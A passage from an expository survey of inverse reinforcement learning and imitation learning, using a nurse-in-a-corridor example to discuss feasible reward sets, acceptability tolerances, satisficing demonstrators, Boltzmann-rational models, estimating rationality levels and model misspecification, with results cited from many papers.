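Other rules have a similar effect because of where ties lie in the feasible set. If waiting ties with passing left, a tiny increase in the value of waiting would make the nurse's choice suboptimal, so a reward that produces the tie is at the edge of the set. Rewards away from that edge make waiting strictly worse. Lazzati and Metelli choose the centroid, the average of the set. Some rewards in the set make waiting worse than the nurse's actions and none make it better, so their average makes it worse. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues offer an optional penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and they note that it is closely related to choosing from the interior of the set.

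If a learned reward gives waiting a low score, an engineer should check whether other feasible rewards do too. If they don't, the low score came from the rule for choosing among them, and flagging waiting as unacceptable because of that score would be no better justified than flagging it because nobody demonstrated it.

### How much worse is too bad?

Suppose the observer somehow learns the nurse's exact reward, and it is the original one, which also takes off a point for each minute. Passing the bed on either side takes a minute and is worth 9, waiting is worth 7, and pushing the bed is worth −41. If the other corridor takes three minutes, it is worth 7 too. The observer can now rank every action, but still has to decide how far below the best an action can fall before it becomes unacceptable. One way is to choose a tolerance, ε, and accept any action for which

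Q(s,a) ≥ V(s) − ε

where V(s) is the value of the best action, here 9. With a tolerance of 1, waiting is unacceptable, but so is the detour that the nurse took twice. A tolerance of 2 admits both, and a tolerance of 50 admits pushing the bed. Anything from 2 to just under 50 gives the right answer here. That seems like a comfortable margin, but the list has no borderline actions on it, such as squeezing past close enough to brush the patient's drip stand.

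The tolerance also depends on the units of the reward. If we double every score, an optimal nurse behaves as before, but waiting now falls 4 points short instead of 2, so the tolerance that used to allow it now rules it out. Kim and colleagues remove this ambiguity by making all the rewards sum to one, and they note that anyone using another scale must adjust the tolerance to match. We can't infer the right tolerance from behaviour alone, so somebody has to choose it, as Song and Marrero did when they allowed a loss of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years.

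People often behave as if they had such a threshold themselves. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing something good enough instead of the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that will do. In the paper's simple model, an agent scores each action by multiplying the share of past trials on which it took that action by how far the action's value is above or below an aspiration level.

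Suppose the nurse's aspiration level is 6. Passing left then scores 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 1.5, and the detour scores 0.2 × (7 − 6) = 0.2. Waiting would also exceed the aspiration level, but it scores zero because the nurse has never tried it. The nurse therefore keeps passing on the left and never learns that waiting is also good enough. With an aspiration level of 10, every action the nurse had tried would have a negative score, and the nurse would try something new. So if the nurse is satisficing, the fact that they never wait may show only that another action was already good enough.

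### Learning from someone who settles for good enough

The assumption that a demonstrator always acts optimally fits such a nurse badly. The nurse twice took a three-minute detour when a one-minute route was open, so an observer who makes this assumption must conclude that the nurse either doesn't care about time at all or cares about something that makes up for the delay.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume instead that each demonstration was merely acceptable to the person who gave it. They define a run as acceptable if its total cost is below a threshold. The learner isn't given the threshold or the weight the demonstrator puts on each kind of cost, and both may change from run to run, for example as the demonstrator gets tired or gains experience. They do give the learner a list of cost features, such as time taken, and assume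 that the demonstrator prefers less of each.

This is enough to judge some undemonstrated actions. If a new run is no worse than a demonstration on every feature, its cost can't be higher, whatever the weights are. The demonstrator accepted the demonstration, so the new run is acceptable by the same standard. Suppose the features are minutes taken and risk of injury. Waiting takes three minutes and endangers nobody, exactly like the detour, so an observer can conclude that waiting was acceptable whenever the nurse found the detour acceptable. Lifting the tray is faster than the detour but riskier, so the observer can't conclude the same about it.

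However, the argument works only if the list of features is complete. If the nurse also cares about keeping the corridor clear, waiting is worse than the detour on that feature, and the guarantee no longer holds. A run that fails the comparison may still be acceptable, since it could be a little worse on one feature and much better on another. The method can therefore show that some actions are acceptable, but it can't show that an action is unacceptable.

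To train a policy, Shah and colleagues measure how far a run is from this guarantee. For a run ξ and a demonstration ξ̃, with f_k for the cost on feature k, the measure is

Σ_k max(0, α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1)

This measure is zero only if the run beats the demonstration on every feature by at least 1/α_k, where α_k is a number the algorithm adjusts. The algorithm then improves the policy by trial and error, using this measure in place of a learned reward.

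They tested several versions of the method on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately imperfect controller. Their main score measures how often the learner's runs match or beat a demonstration on every feature, relative to how often the demonstrations match or beat one another. On a spacecraft-landing task, behaviour cloning, an older method, scored 0.00, while the new versions scored between 0.49 and 2.24. But an older method had the highest score on three of the five tasks. On a walking task, behaviour cloning scored 8.73 and none of the new versions exceeded 2.15. However, each older method that won a task scored zero on at least two others, so the new method's advantage was mainly consistency.

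A method can earn a high reward and still score low on acceptability. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, T-REX, which infers a reward from ranked demonstrations, earned 199 out of a possible 200 points, but its acceptability score was only 0.04. It kept the pole up by moving the cart much more than the demonstrations had. It is unclear whether anyone would object to this, because the score was calculated from cost features and the demonstrators didn't judge the behavior themselves.

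Shah and colleagues also collected landings from people using a game controller, who averaged 173 points. One version of the method averaged 193, while behaviour cloning averaged −75. The other four versions averaged between −487 and 6, so success with human demonstrators depended heavily on the version.

### Demonstrators with a stated margin of error

Another way to relax optimality is to keep the inequality but allow some slack. Kim and colleagues suppose that someone can state, for each demonstrator, the most that the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible:

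best achievable reward − demonstrator's average reward ≤ ε

Under the reward that penalizes time, the nurse's eight one-minute runs and two detours average 8.6 points, 0.4 less than the best. Strict optimality would exclude that reward, while a margin of 0.4 or more keeps it in the feasible set. With a margin of ε, the observer may also believe that an action the nurse never took is better than the nurse's average by up to ε, whereas under strict optimality it can at most tie with the nurse's actions. There is still no limit on how much worse it can be.

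When there are several demonstrators, the method keeps only the rewards that fit all of them, so each new demonstrator can remove rewards but never add any. Kim and colleagues proved that this can come close to recovering the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator, even if none of the actual demonstrators is nearly optimal. The result requires that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and that the stated margins don't exclude the rewards to be recovered.

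Kim and colleagues' main experiment is a good test of what happens when most demonstrators pass up a good action. It used a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators. Each demonstrator knew about a different shortcut and ignored the rest, so with all 20 present, 19 ignored any given shortcut. The researchers measured how far the best policy, which uses every shortcut, fell short of optimal under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a standard method that fits one reward to everyone's pooled behaviour, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because pooling favours what most demonstrators do.

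They found a similar difference with a small language model that had to choose arithmetic tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned score ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time with the new method and 32.3% with the pooled method. A constant reward would get 50%.

The demonstrators in both experiments were artificial, and what they didn't know was unusually well defined. With real people, someone also has to set the margins. A margin that is too small can exclude the true reward, while one that is too large excludes very few rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large margin and reducing it while checking the results, which is sensible but requires an independent way to tell good results from bad.

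### What the teacher meant to do

The nurse might also have meant to do something slightly different from what the robot recorded. Counter-BC, the method in Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), assumes that each recorded action is the intended action plus some error, and that all the demonstrations are attempts at one underlying policy. It learns by copying and doesn't infer a reward, but like the methods above it treats actions nobody demonstrated as possibly right.

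For each recorded action, the algorithm treats every action within a radius Δ as one the teacher might have meant. It then trains a policy to choose confidently within each neighbourhood. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar situations, the learned policy is usually simpler and smoother than the recorded one. The method is ordinary behaviour cloning when Δ is zero, but when Δ is very large, almost any consistent behaviour fits, including behaviour that ignores the teacher.

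In the main experiment, 20 people each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck, sometimes missing. Sagheb and Losey trained each method 50 times on samples of 10 to 160 seconds of this data. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than behaviour cloning and two other methods designed for noisy teachers, and needed less time per hit. In simulated tasks with real and artificial teachers, its average improvement over behaviour cloning was 10% at a road intersection, 21% at moving a can, 39% at balancing a pole and 2,370% at car racing. Behaviour cloning must have done very badly at car racing for the improvement to be that large.

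Counter-BC can thus improve on a clumsy teacher by doing things the teacher never did. But an action's closeness to a demonstrated one is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. Sagheb and Losey scale actions so that the largest has length 1, and mostly use a radius of 0.4 around each demonstrated action. If the nurse passes the bed at full speed, standing still is at a distance of 1, well outside the radius. A 20-degree swerve towards the patient is at a distance of about 0.35, so the algorithm would treat it as something the nurse might have meant. Sagheb and Losey recommend a smaller radius or a different measure of distance when nearby numbers represent very different behaviour.

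Counter-BC also has trouble with tasks that can be done well in several ways. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, for example, Sagheb and Losey expect the robot to learn only one. Trained on the nurse's runs, Counter-BC might learn to pass on the left very smoothly but drop two of the three acceptable actions the nurse demonstrated.

### Watching the same person in other tasks

More runs past the same bed can't show whether the reward penalises standing still, but a different task can. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a part that the person brings to every task, such as a concern for safety, and a part specific to the task, which the robot knows. The robot then watches the same person as the task changes.

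Suppose the hospital offers the nurse 50 points for waiting behind the bed. If standing still carries no penalty, waiting is worth 60 and passing is worth 10, so an optimal nurse waits. If the penalty is 100, waiting is worth −40 and the nurse passes. The robot can therefore tell the two rewards apart with one task. If the penalty could be anything from 0 to 100, the robot can halve the remaining range with each task by changing the bonus, and seven tasks will locate the penalty to within a point. Because the robot knows the size of the bonus, it also learns the scale of the nurse's reward, which it could not learn from the original ten runs.

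Amin and colleagues proved that a robot free to design the tasks can do this for every situation at once. The number of tasks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The robot still cannot determine a constant added to every reward, but that constant does not affect anyone's behaviour.

Real robots seldom get to design the tasks, so Amin and colleagues also considered tasks that arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The robot proposes what to do in each task. If the proposal falls short of the best by no more than a tolerance ε, the person is satisfied, and otherwise the person shows the robot the best behaviour. The robot keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out about half of the region, although the robot then has to enclose what is left in a slightly larger, simpler shape. If the reward has d unknown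 parameters, each between −1 and 1, the robot makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however many tasks there are. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. This is a worst-case guarantee and a typical robot might make far fewer, but it's an uncomfortable number if any of the mistakes can hurt someone. The proofs also require a person who always knows and shows the best behaviour.

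In this arrangement the person also judges what the robot proposes, which provides information that demonstrations lack. If the robot proposes to wait and the nurse is satisfied, the robot learns that waiting is at most ε worse than the best option. This works only if the nurse would notice a bad proposal. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a tray that arrives two minutes late, but much less so for a one-in-twenty chance of injury, which the nurse could easily miss after watching the robot pass the bed safely a few times.

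## What changes if the demonstrator is assumed to choose better actions more often?

An observer who assumes that the nurse always acts optimally must conclude from a single push of the bed, even a mistaken one, that pushing it is as good as any other action in that situation. A weaker assumption is that the nurse takes better actions more often than worse ones, but may occasionally take any of them. How often the nurse takes an action is then evidence of how good it is, and an action the nurse has never taken may be only slightly worse than the one the nurse takes most often.

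The usual version of this assumption is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes each action with probability

P(a|s) = exp(β · Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s,b))

where the sum runs over every available action b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β says how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At zero, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the best actions take up nearly all of the probability. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the standard model. Some versions replace Q with a "soft" value, which allows for the demonstrator's own later mistakes, and the closely related maximum entropy model covers whole sequences of actions.

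If we divide the probability of one action by that of another, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms then gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (1/β) · ln( P(a|s) / P(b|s) )

so an observer who knows β can turn frequencies into differences in value. Suppose the nurse takes some action once for every fifty uses of the favourite. The logarithm of 50 is 3.9, so the action is worse than the favourite by 3.9 if β is 1, but by only 0.39 if β is 10.

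### Where the formula comes from

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to Luce's axiom of choice in psychology, which implies that people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, this gives the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1.

One argument for the exponential treats choosing well as work. Suppose the nurse starts out indifferent among k actions and has to make an effort to find out which are better. The effort costs 1/β times a standard measure of how far the nurse's probabilities p(a) have moved from an even split. The nurse then picks the probabilities that maximise

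Σ p(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(k · p(a))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another makes no difference, so Q(a) − (1/β) ln p(a) is the same for every action. Therefore ln p(a) equals β · Q(a) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula again. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this as a theoretical justification of the model, where β is the amount of effort the person can put in. On this reading, a nurse in a hurry has a lower β than a rested one.

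*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification for the Boltzmann distribution. Of all the probability distributions that match certain facts about someone's behaviour, it is the most spread out, so using it assumes the least beyond those facts. Rival models add a random disturbance to the value of each option and have the person take the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the Boltzmann formula exactly, while other distributions give somewhat different probabilities. The formula is therefore a reasonable default, but nobody has derived it from facts about how nurses choose.

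### Why behaviour cannot reveal β

The formula contains β and Q only as a product. Q values of 1, 0.9 and −1 with a β of 5 produce the same behaviour as Q values of 5, 4.5 and −5 with a β of 1. We therefore can't distinguish a reliable nurse with mild preferences from an unreliable nurse with strong ones, however long we watch. This ambiguity is in addition to the others in the reward.

Getting β wrong does not spoil everything. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with unlimited data an observer who assumes the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. But whether an action is within the tolerance depends on the size of its gap from the best, which an observer who assumes the wrong β will estimate as

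true gap × (true β / assumed β)

Suppose waiting is 0.1 worse than the best action, pushing the bed is 2 worse, and the observer tolerates a gap of up to 0.45. If the observer assumes a β five times too high, pushing the bed appears only 0.4 worse, so the observer doesn't flag it. If the assumed β is five times too low, waiting appears 0.5 worse, so the observer flags it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the settings in which to watch an expert, so that the learned reward also works elsewhere. Its main guarantees assume that β, which sets how strongly the expert favors better actions, is known. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantees include an additional error that more demonstrations do not remove, and the bound on that error grows with the square of the mismatch.

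### The corridor with a fallible nurse

Suppose that each of the three actions the nurse demonstrated is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.9, and lifting the tray over the patient and pushing the bed are worth −1 each. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three demonstrated actions | 24% | 28% | 33% |
| Waiting | 22% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Each of the two bad actions | 3% | 0.001% | practically zero |
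| Chance that ten runs include no waiting | 9% | 16% | 98% |
| Chance that ten runs include a bad action | 49% | 0.03% | practically zero |

With a β of 5, about one in six sets of ten demonstrations doesn't include waiting, even though waiting is nearly as good as the nurse's best action. Suppose the observer initially gives a 20% probability that waiting is as bad as pushing the bed. Ten demonstrations without waiting multiply the odds by 6.3 and raise that probability to 61%. If β is 50, the same ten demonstrations leave it at about 20%, because such a reliable nurse would hardly ever choose to wait even if waiting were only slightly worse than the best action.

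If the nurse is less reliable, with a β of 1, there is about an even chance that at least one of the ten demonstrations shows the nurse lifting the tray over the patient or pushing the bed. An observer who treats everything demonstrated as acceptable would then wrongly approve that action.

### How rare is too rare?

A fixed probability threshold, the obvious way to turn these probabilities into flags, can flag correct actions and miss wrong ones. Suppose visitors ask the hospital's staff when visiting hours end. The staff give the right time in 97 equally good wordings, each making up 1% of their answers. The other 3% of the time, they give last year's closing time out of habit, always in the same words. A rule that flags any answer with a probability below 2% flags every correct answer and passes the wrong one, so its precision is zero. A threshold above 3% catches the wrong answer but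 also flags every correct one, so its precision is about 1%.

This happens because probabilities add up to 1, so each good answer gets a lower probability when there are more of them. Comparing each answer with the most common one avoids the problem, because under the Boltzmann model the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the two values and β. Each correct wording is a third as common as the most common answer, so a rule that flags answers less than a tenth as common doesn't flag any correct wording. The rule also fails to flag the wrong answer, because that answer is the most common one.

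A third possibility is to flag any action whose estimated value is more than ε below the best. If the estimates come from the same frequencies, this is the relative rule in different units, since it flags an action exactly when

P(a|s) / P(favourite|s) < exp(−β · ε)

When ε is 0.5, the cut-off is 61% of the favourite's probability if β is 1, and 8% if β is 5. In the visiting-hours example, the correct answers are 0.22 below the wrong one when β is 5, so the rule passes everything. When β is 1, they are 1.1 below it, so the rule flags all 97.

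| Rule | 97 correct answers | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 2% | All flagged | Passes |
| Less than a tenth as common as the favourite | All pass | Passes |
| Value more than 0.5 below the best, estimated from these answers with β = 5 | All pass | Passes |
| The same value rule, with β = 1 | All flagged | Passes |
| Value below the best, checked against the current timetable | All pass | Flagged |

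Only the last rule works, because it uses information that isn't in the staff's answers. Inverse reinforcement learning can sometimes supply such information, since a reward learned in many situations may show that a habit in one of them is bad. A value threshold also helps when people differ in reliability. A nurse with a β of 1 pushes the bed 14% as often as they pass on the left, so a relative cut-off of one tenth would allow pushing. The same cut-off would rule out pushing for a nurse with a β of 5. A value threshold can give the same result for both nurses, but only if the observer knows each nurse's β.

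### Red buses and blue buses

The formula also handles near-duplicate options badly. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then introduces a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Because the three options are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one third. The chance that the commuter drives falls from 50% to 33%, even though the new colour is no reason to drive less. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960.

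A robot has many near-duplicate actions, since any path can be shifted by a centimetre. If the designer again splits waiting into three lengths, each worth 0.9, a nurse with a β of 5 should wait on 38% of runs, compared with 17% without the split. After ten runs without any waiting, the observer is then 97% sure that waiting is bad, compared with 61% without the split.

Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. For a list of actions, and with β written in, their rule becomes

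P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s,a)) / Σ sim(a,b)

The similarity sim(a,b) is highest when two options have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. Three identical ways of waiting each have their weight divided by three, so together they count as much as a single one.

To test the correction, Bobu and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A different group saw the same left-hand path with three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected model predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. The second group had only 37 people, so the study is much stronger evidence against the Boltzmann formula than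 for the exact correction.

The evidence is mixed on whether better predictions lead to better inferences about what people want. In simulations, each model inferred rewards more accurately when the simulated demonstrators followed it, so the benefit depends on which model real people resemble. The team also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. These people's true rewards were unknown, so the researchers checked how consistent each method's conclusions were when they changed the sample of alternative paths. With one person's demonstration at a time, the correction made the conclusions more consistent in two of the three tasks, mainly when the sample was small. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the correction made the conclusions less consistent.

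### Estimating β

Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues instead estimated it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) by giving people a known reward to pursue and finding the β that best fit their choices. Suppose the hospital in the corridor example asks the nurse to act on the scores above. The best-fitting β is the one at which the model's average score equals the nurse's. An average of 0.85 corresponds to a β of about 1, 0.98 to about 5, and 0.99 to 10. Because the last two averages are so close, it takes a great many runs to distinguish a good demonstrator from a very good one.

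In simulations with Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, robots that used an estimated β did about as well as robots told the true one. When the demonstrators were very unreliable, they did much better than robots that assumed a β of 1. Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people on a grid with deliberately slippery controls, estimating each person's β from four tasks and using it in a fifth. Using the estimate helped when the robot learned from demonstrations, but made little difference when it learned from people's comparisons of two paths, which were almost perfect anyway. Seven people is a very small sample, and outside a laboratory it can be hard to get someone to pursue a reward that isn't their own.

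If the observer has to guess β, a low guess is usually safer. Ghosal and colleagues show that if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, the true reward fits the data as well as any other, whatever β the observer assumes. But if the demonstrator makes a mistake that loses Δ in reward, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β · Δ). Suppose the nurse pushes the bed once, losing 2 in reward. An observer who assumes a β of 1 gives the push a probability of 3% under the true reward and can attribute it to carelessness. An observer who assumes a β of 5 gives it a probability of less than 1 in 22,000, and will prefer almost any reward that makes pushing the bed look sensible.

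Bajgar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a newer method. They simulated four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each with all four values of β. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the right value mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate. For flagging, though, a low guess makes every gap look larger and so raises more false alarms on actions like waiting.

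### When the nurse does not fit the model

The Boltzmann model treats every regularity in the nurse's choices as a preference. Passing left and taking the other corridor are equally good, but through habit and chance the nurse passed left five times and took the other corridor twice. With a β of 5, the formula therefore makes the other corridor 0.18 worse. Waiting, which the nurse never chose, is actually worse, but only by 0.1.

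When the demonstrator is unaware of an option, a longer record can mislead the observer further. If it has never occurred to the nurse to wait, the sum in the formula's denominator should not include waiting. An observer who includes it multiplies the odds that waiting is bad by about 1.2 on every run, or by about 100 million after a hundred runs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports earlier research in which wrong assumptions about the available options had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

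People can also misjudge their options in systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated short-sighted person who takes a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to enter their planning. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In the paper's simulations, when the robot knew about the biases, they sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped it. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than any differences between the biases did.

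Adjusting β makes up for some of this. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β improved the inferred reward when simulated people were short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Robots given the exact bias often did much better than those that only estimated β. The model could fit extremely short-sighted people well, but it fitted them about equally well under every reward, so the robot learned little about what they wanted.

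Some recent papers give the demonstrator more than one β. A nurse might choose routes well but steer badly, and a single β would not distinguish the two skills. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one β for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training AI models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs, varies β according to how reliable each comparison is likely to be. A nurse who is new to the ward may also improve with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann choice is not itself a model of learning. That paper lets the demonstrator act on estimated values whose total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

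### Reasons missing from the model

The nurse may also care about something the observer has left out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such omissions inevitable. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect them. The robot infers β and the reward together, with the scale of the possible rewards fixed in advance. If a person keeps pushing the robot's arm down towards the table, and the robot has no feature for distance from the table, the pushes look random under every reward it can consider. The estimated β is then low for all of these rewards, which suggests that the robot should not take the pushes as evidence for any of them.

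A low β may come from a careless person or an incomplete list of features. In either case, the robot has less reason to flag departures from what the person does. The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. As Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge, the robot may explain the person's behaviour fairly well with the features it has and attribute the rest to noise, especially when it has many features.

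A demonstrator may also neglect something they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β for how much attention the demonstrator pays to it. A demonstration depends only on attention multiplied by importance, so the problem of scale recurs for every feature. If the nurse often brushes past drip stands, the stands may not matter, or the nurse may not have been thinking about them. The robot therefore asks for another demonstration in which the person attends to particular features. It assumes that attention has changed but importance has not, which helps it recover the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons, setting β to zero for any feature the person is likely to ignore in a given question.

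### How much does a wrong model matter?

No model of the nurse will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Joar Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that if they don't, we should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, obtained both a discouraging result and an encouraging one. When actions are continuous, they proved, one can always construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose data lead to an enormous error in the reward. The construction is contrived, since it changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny regions around the very actions in the data. The encouraging result is a bound:

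average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

Here the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the demonstrator's actual choices differ from the predicted ones, in the situations the demonstrator visits. The number c comes from the assumption that, roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails.

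They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the researchers moved their model of the players from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to copy these people.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their conclusion is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, because the bound depends on an assumption about choices and on the data singling out one reward, which we have seen a demonstrator's behaviour usually doesn't do. An engineer should check that both conditions hold before relying on the bound.

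In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate identified which errors the Boltzmann model can withstand. With unlimited data, it still leads to the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most likely actions in every situation are the best ones, almost regardless of how likely the other actions are. The hospital staff violate this condition because their most common answer is wrong. Strict optimality withstands no errors. Neither model guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the consequences of actions or about how much the demonstrator discounts later rewards, although small errors of these kinds may do little harm in practice.

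### Is the model worth keeping?

The main objection is that people's failings aren't random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that noise can't explain all of these failings, and that we need richer models of how people reason. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends that AI models remain uncertain about what people want, but warns that they will still reach very wrong conclusions if people's feedback is systematically biased. For example, an observer of the hospital staff could consider every possible reward and still become surer with each answer that last year's closing time is correct.

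A richer model has to be right about the person's particular bias, though, and Hong and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour in similar tasks, which concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge. When nothing is known about the bias, a Boltzmann model with an estimated or deliberately low β is a sensible starting point. Its ranking of actions is more reliable than its estimates of the distances between them, so a flag that depends on an exact distance needs other evidence to support it.

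The model also makes such support easier to use. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It uses the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations and comparisons, and separate formulas for ratings and stops. For example, the chance that a supervisor stops the robot rises with the total value its actions have lost so far. In the paper's experiments, combining several kinds of feedback worked better than relying on one. A nurse who halts the robot as it starts to push the bed provides evidence about an action that a good nurse would almost never demonstrate.

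## What can be learned when each example shows one correct answer out of many?

An observer who uses the Boltzmann model has to know or guess how the nurse chooses among the options. A robot that only has to get past the bed acceptably may not need this knowledge. Joshi and colleagues study this possibility using questions that have many correct answers, where each training example shows one. On a new question, the learner gets full credit for any correct answer. It doesn't have to give the demonstrator's answer or vary its answers as the demonstrator would.

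The learner can apply the examples to new questions only if it assumes some connection between the questions. This assumption can be about the demonstrator or about what makes an answer correct.

### A simple demonstrator or a simple rule

The usual assumption is that the demonstrator follows one of a limited collection of policies. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that correctness follows one of a limited collection of rules, each specifying the correct answers to every question, and they let the demonstrator choose among those answers in any way. For mathematics problems, this means modelling what makes a solution correct rather than how particular students write their solutions.

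If the demonstrator is always right, assuming that the rule for correct answers comes from a limited collection is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy does. We can turn any limited collection of policies into a collection of rules that is no larger, by counting as correct whatever a given policy might do. But a single rule can allow a huge number of policies. Suppose the rule gives each of 20 questions ten correct answers. Even if the demonstrator always chooses evenly from some subset of the correct answers, there are 1,023 possible subsets for each question and more than 10^60 policies in all.

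### When the likeliest explanation gives wrong answers

The standard way to choose a policy from a limited collection is maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the observed examples most probable. It works well when the collection is small and includes the demonstrator's policy. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail badly when the rule that determines which answers are correct is simple but the demonstrator's policy doesn't belong to a small collection.

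In their smallest case, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A strict rule accepts only 0, and a lenient rule accepts both. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0, which fits both rules. The learner considers every policy that gives only correct answers under at least one of the rules, and picks one that makes the demonstrations most likely. That policy answers 0 on the training questions, but its answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that answers 1 to every new question ties for best. If nearly all the test questions are new, this learner can be wrong nearly every time, however many examples it has seen.

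The learner could instead allow only one policy per rule, the one that chooses evenly among the correct answers. This is the size principle again, and it helps here because each 0 doubles the odds of the strict rule, but it does harm in other cases. Suppose there is a single question, with ten correct answers under rule A and eleven under rule B, and the two rules share only one answer. The demonstrator always gives the shared answer, out of habit. Each example has a probability of 1/10 under A and 1/11 under B, so the learner grows more and more confident in A. If B is true, a learner that chooses evenly among A's ten answers is wrong nine times in ten, while repeating the demonstrator's answer would have been right every time. Joshi and colleagues proved that failures of this kind can bring the error arbitrarily close to 100%.

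### A learner that hedges

Their alternative keeps a weight for every rule, starting at 1. For each question, the learner adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the rules under which that answer is correct. It then gives the answer with the highest total. Afterwards it sees a demonstration, which may be a different answer, but nobody tells it whether its own answer was right. It changes the weights as follows:

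- If the demonstrated answer would be wrong under a rule, that rule's weight becomes zero.
- If both answers would be correct under a rule, its weight stays the same.
- If the demonstrated answer would be correct under a rule but the learner's own would be wrong, its weight doubles.

Suppose a robot comes to a corridor with three candidate rules. Passing left and waiting each have a total weight of 2, and passing right has a weight of 1. The robot breaks the tie by passing left, and then the nurse waits.

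| Rule | Acceptable actions here | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, wait | 1 | 1 |
| B | Right, wait | 1 | 2 |
| C | Left | 1 | 0 |

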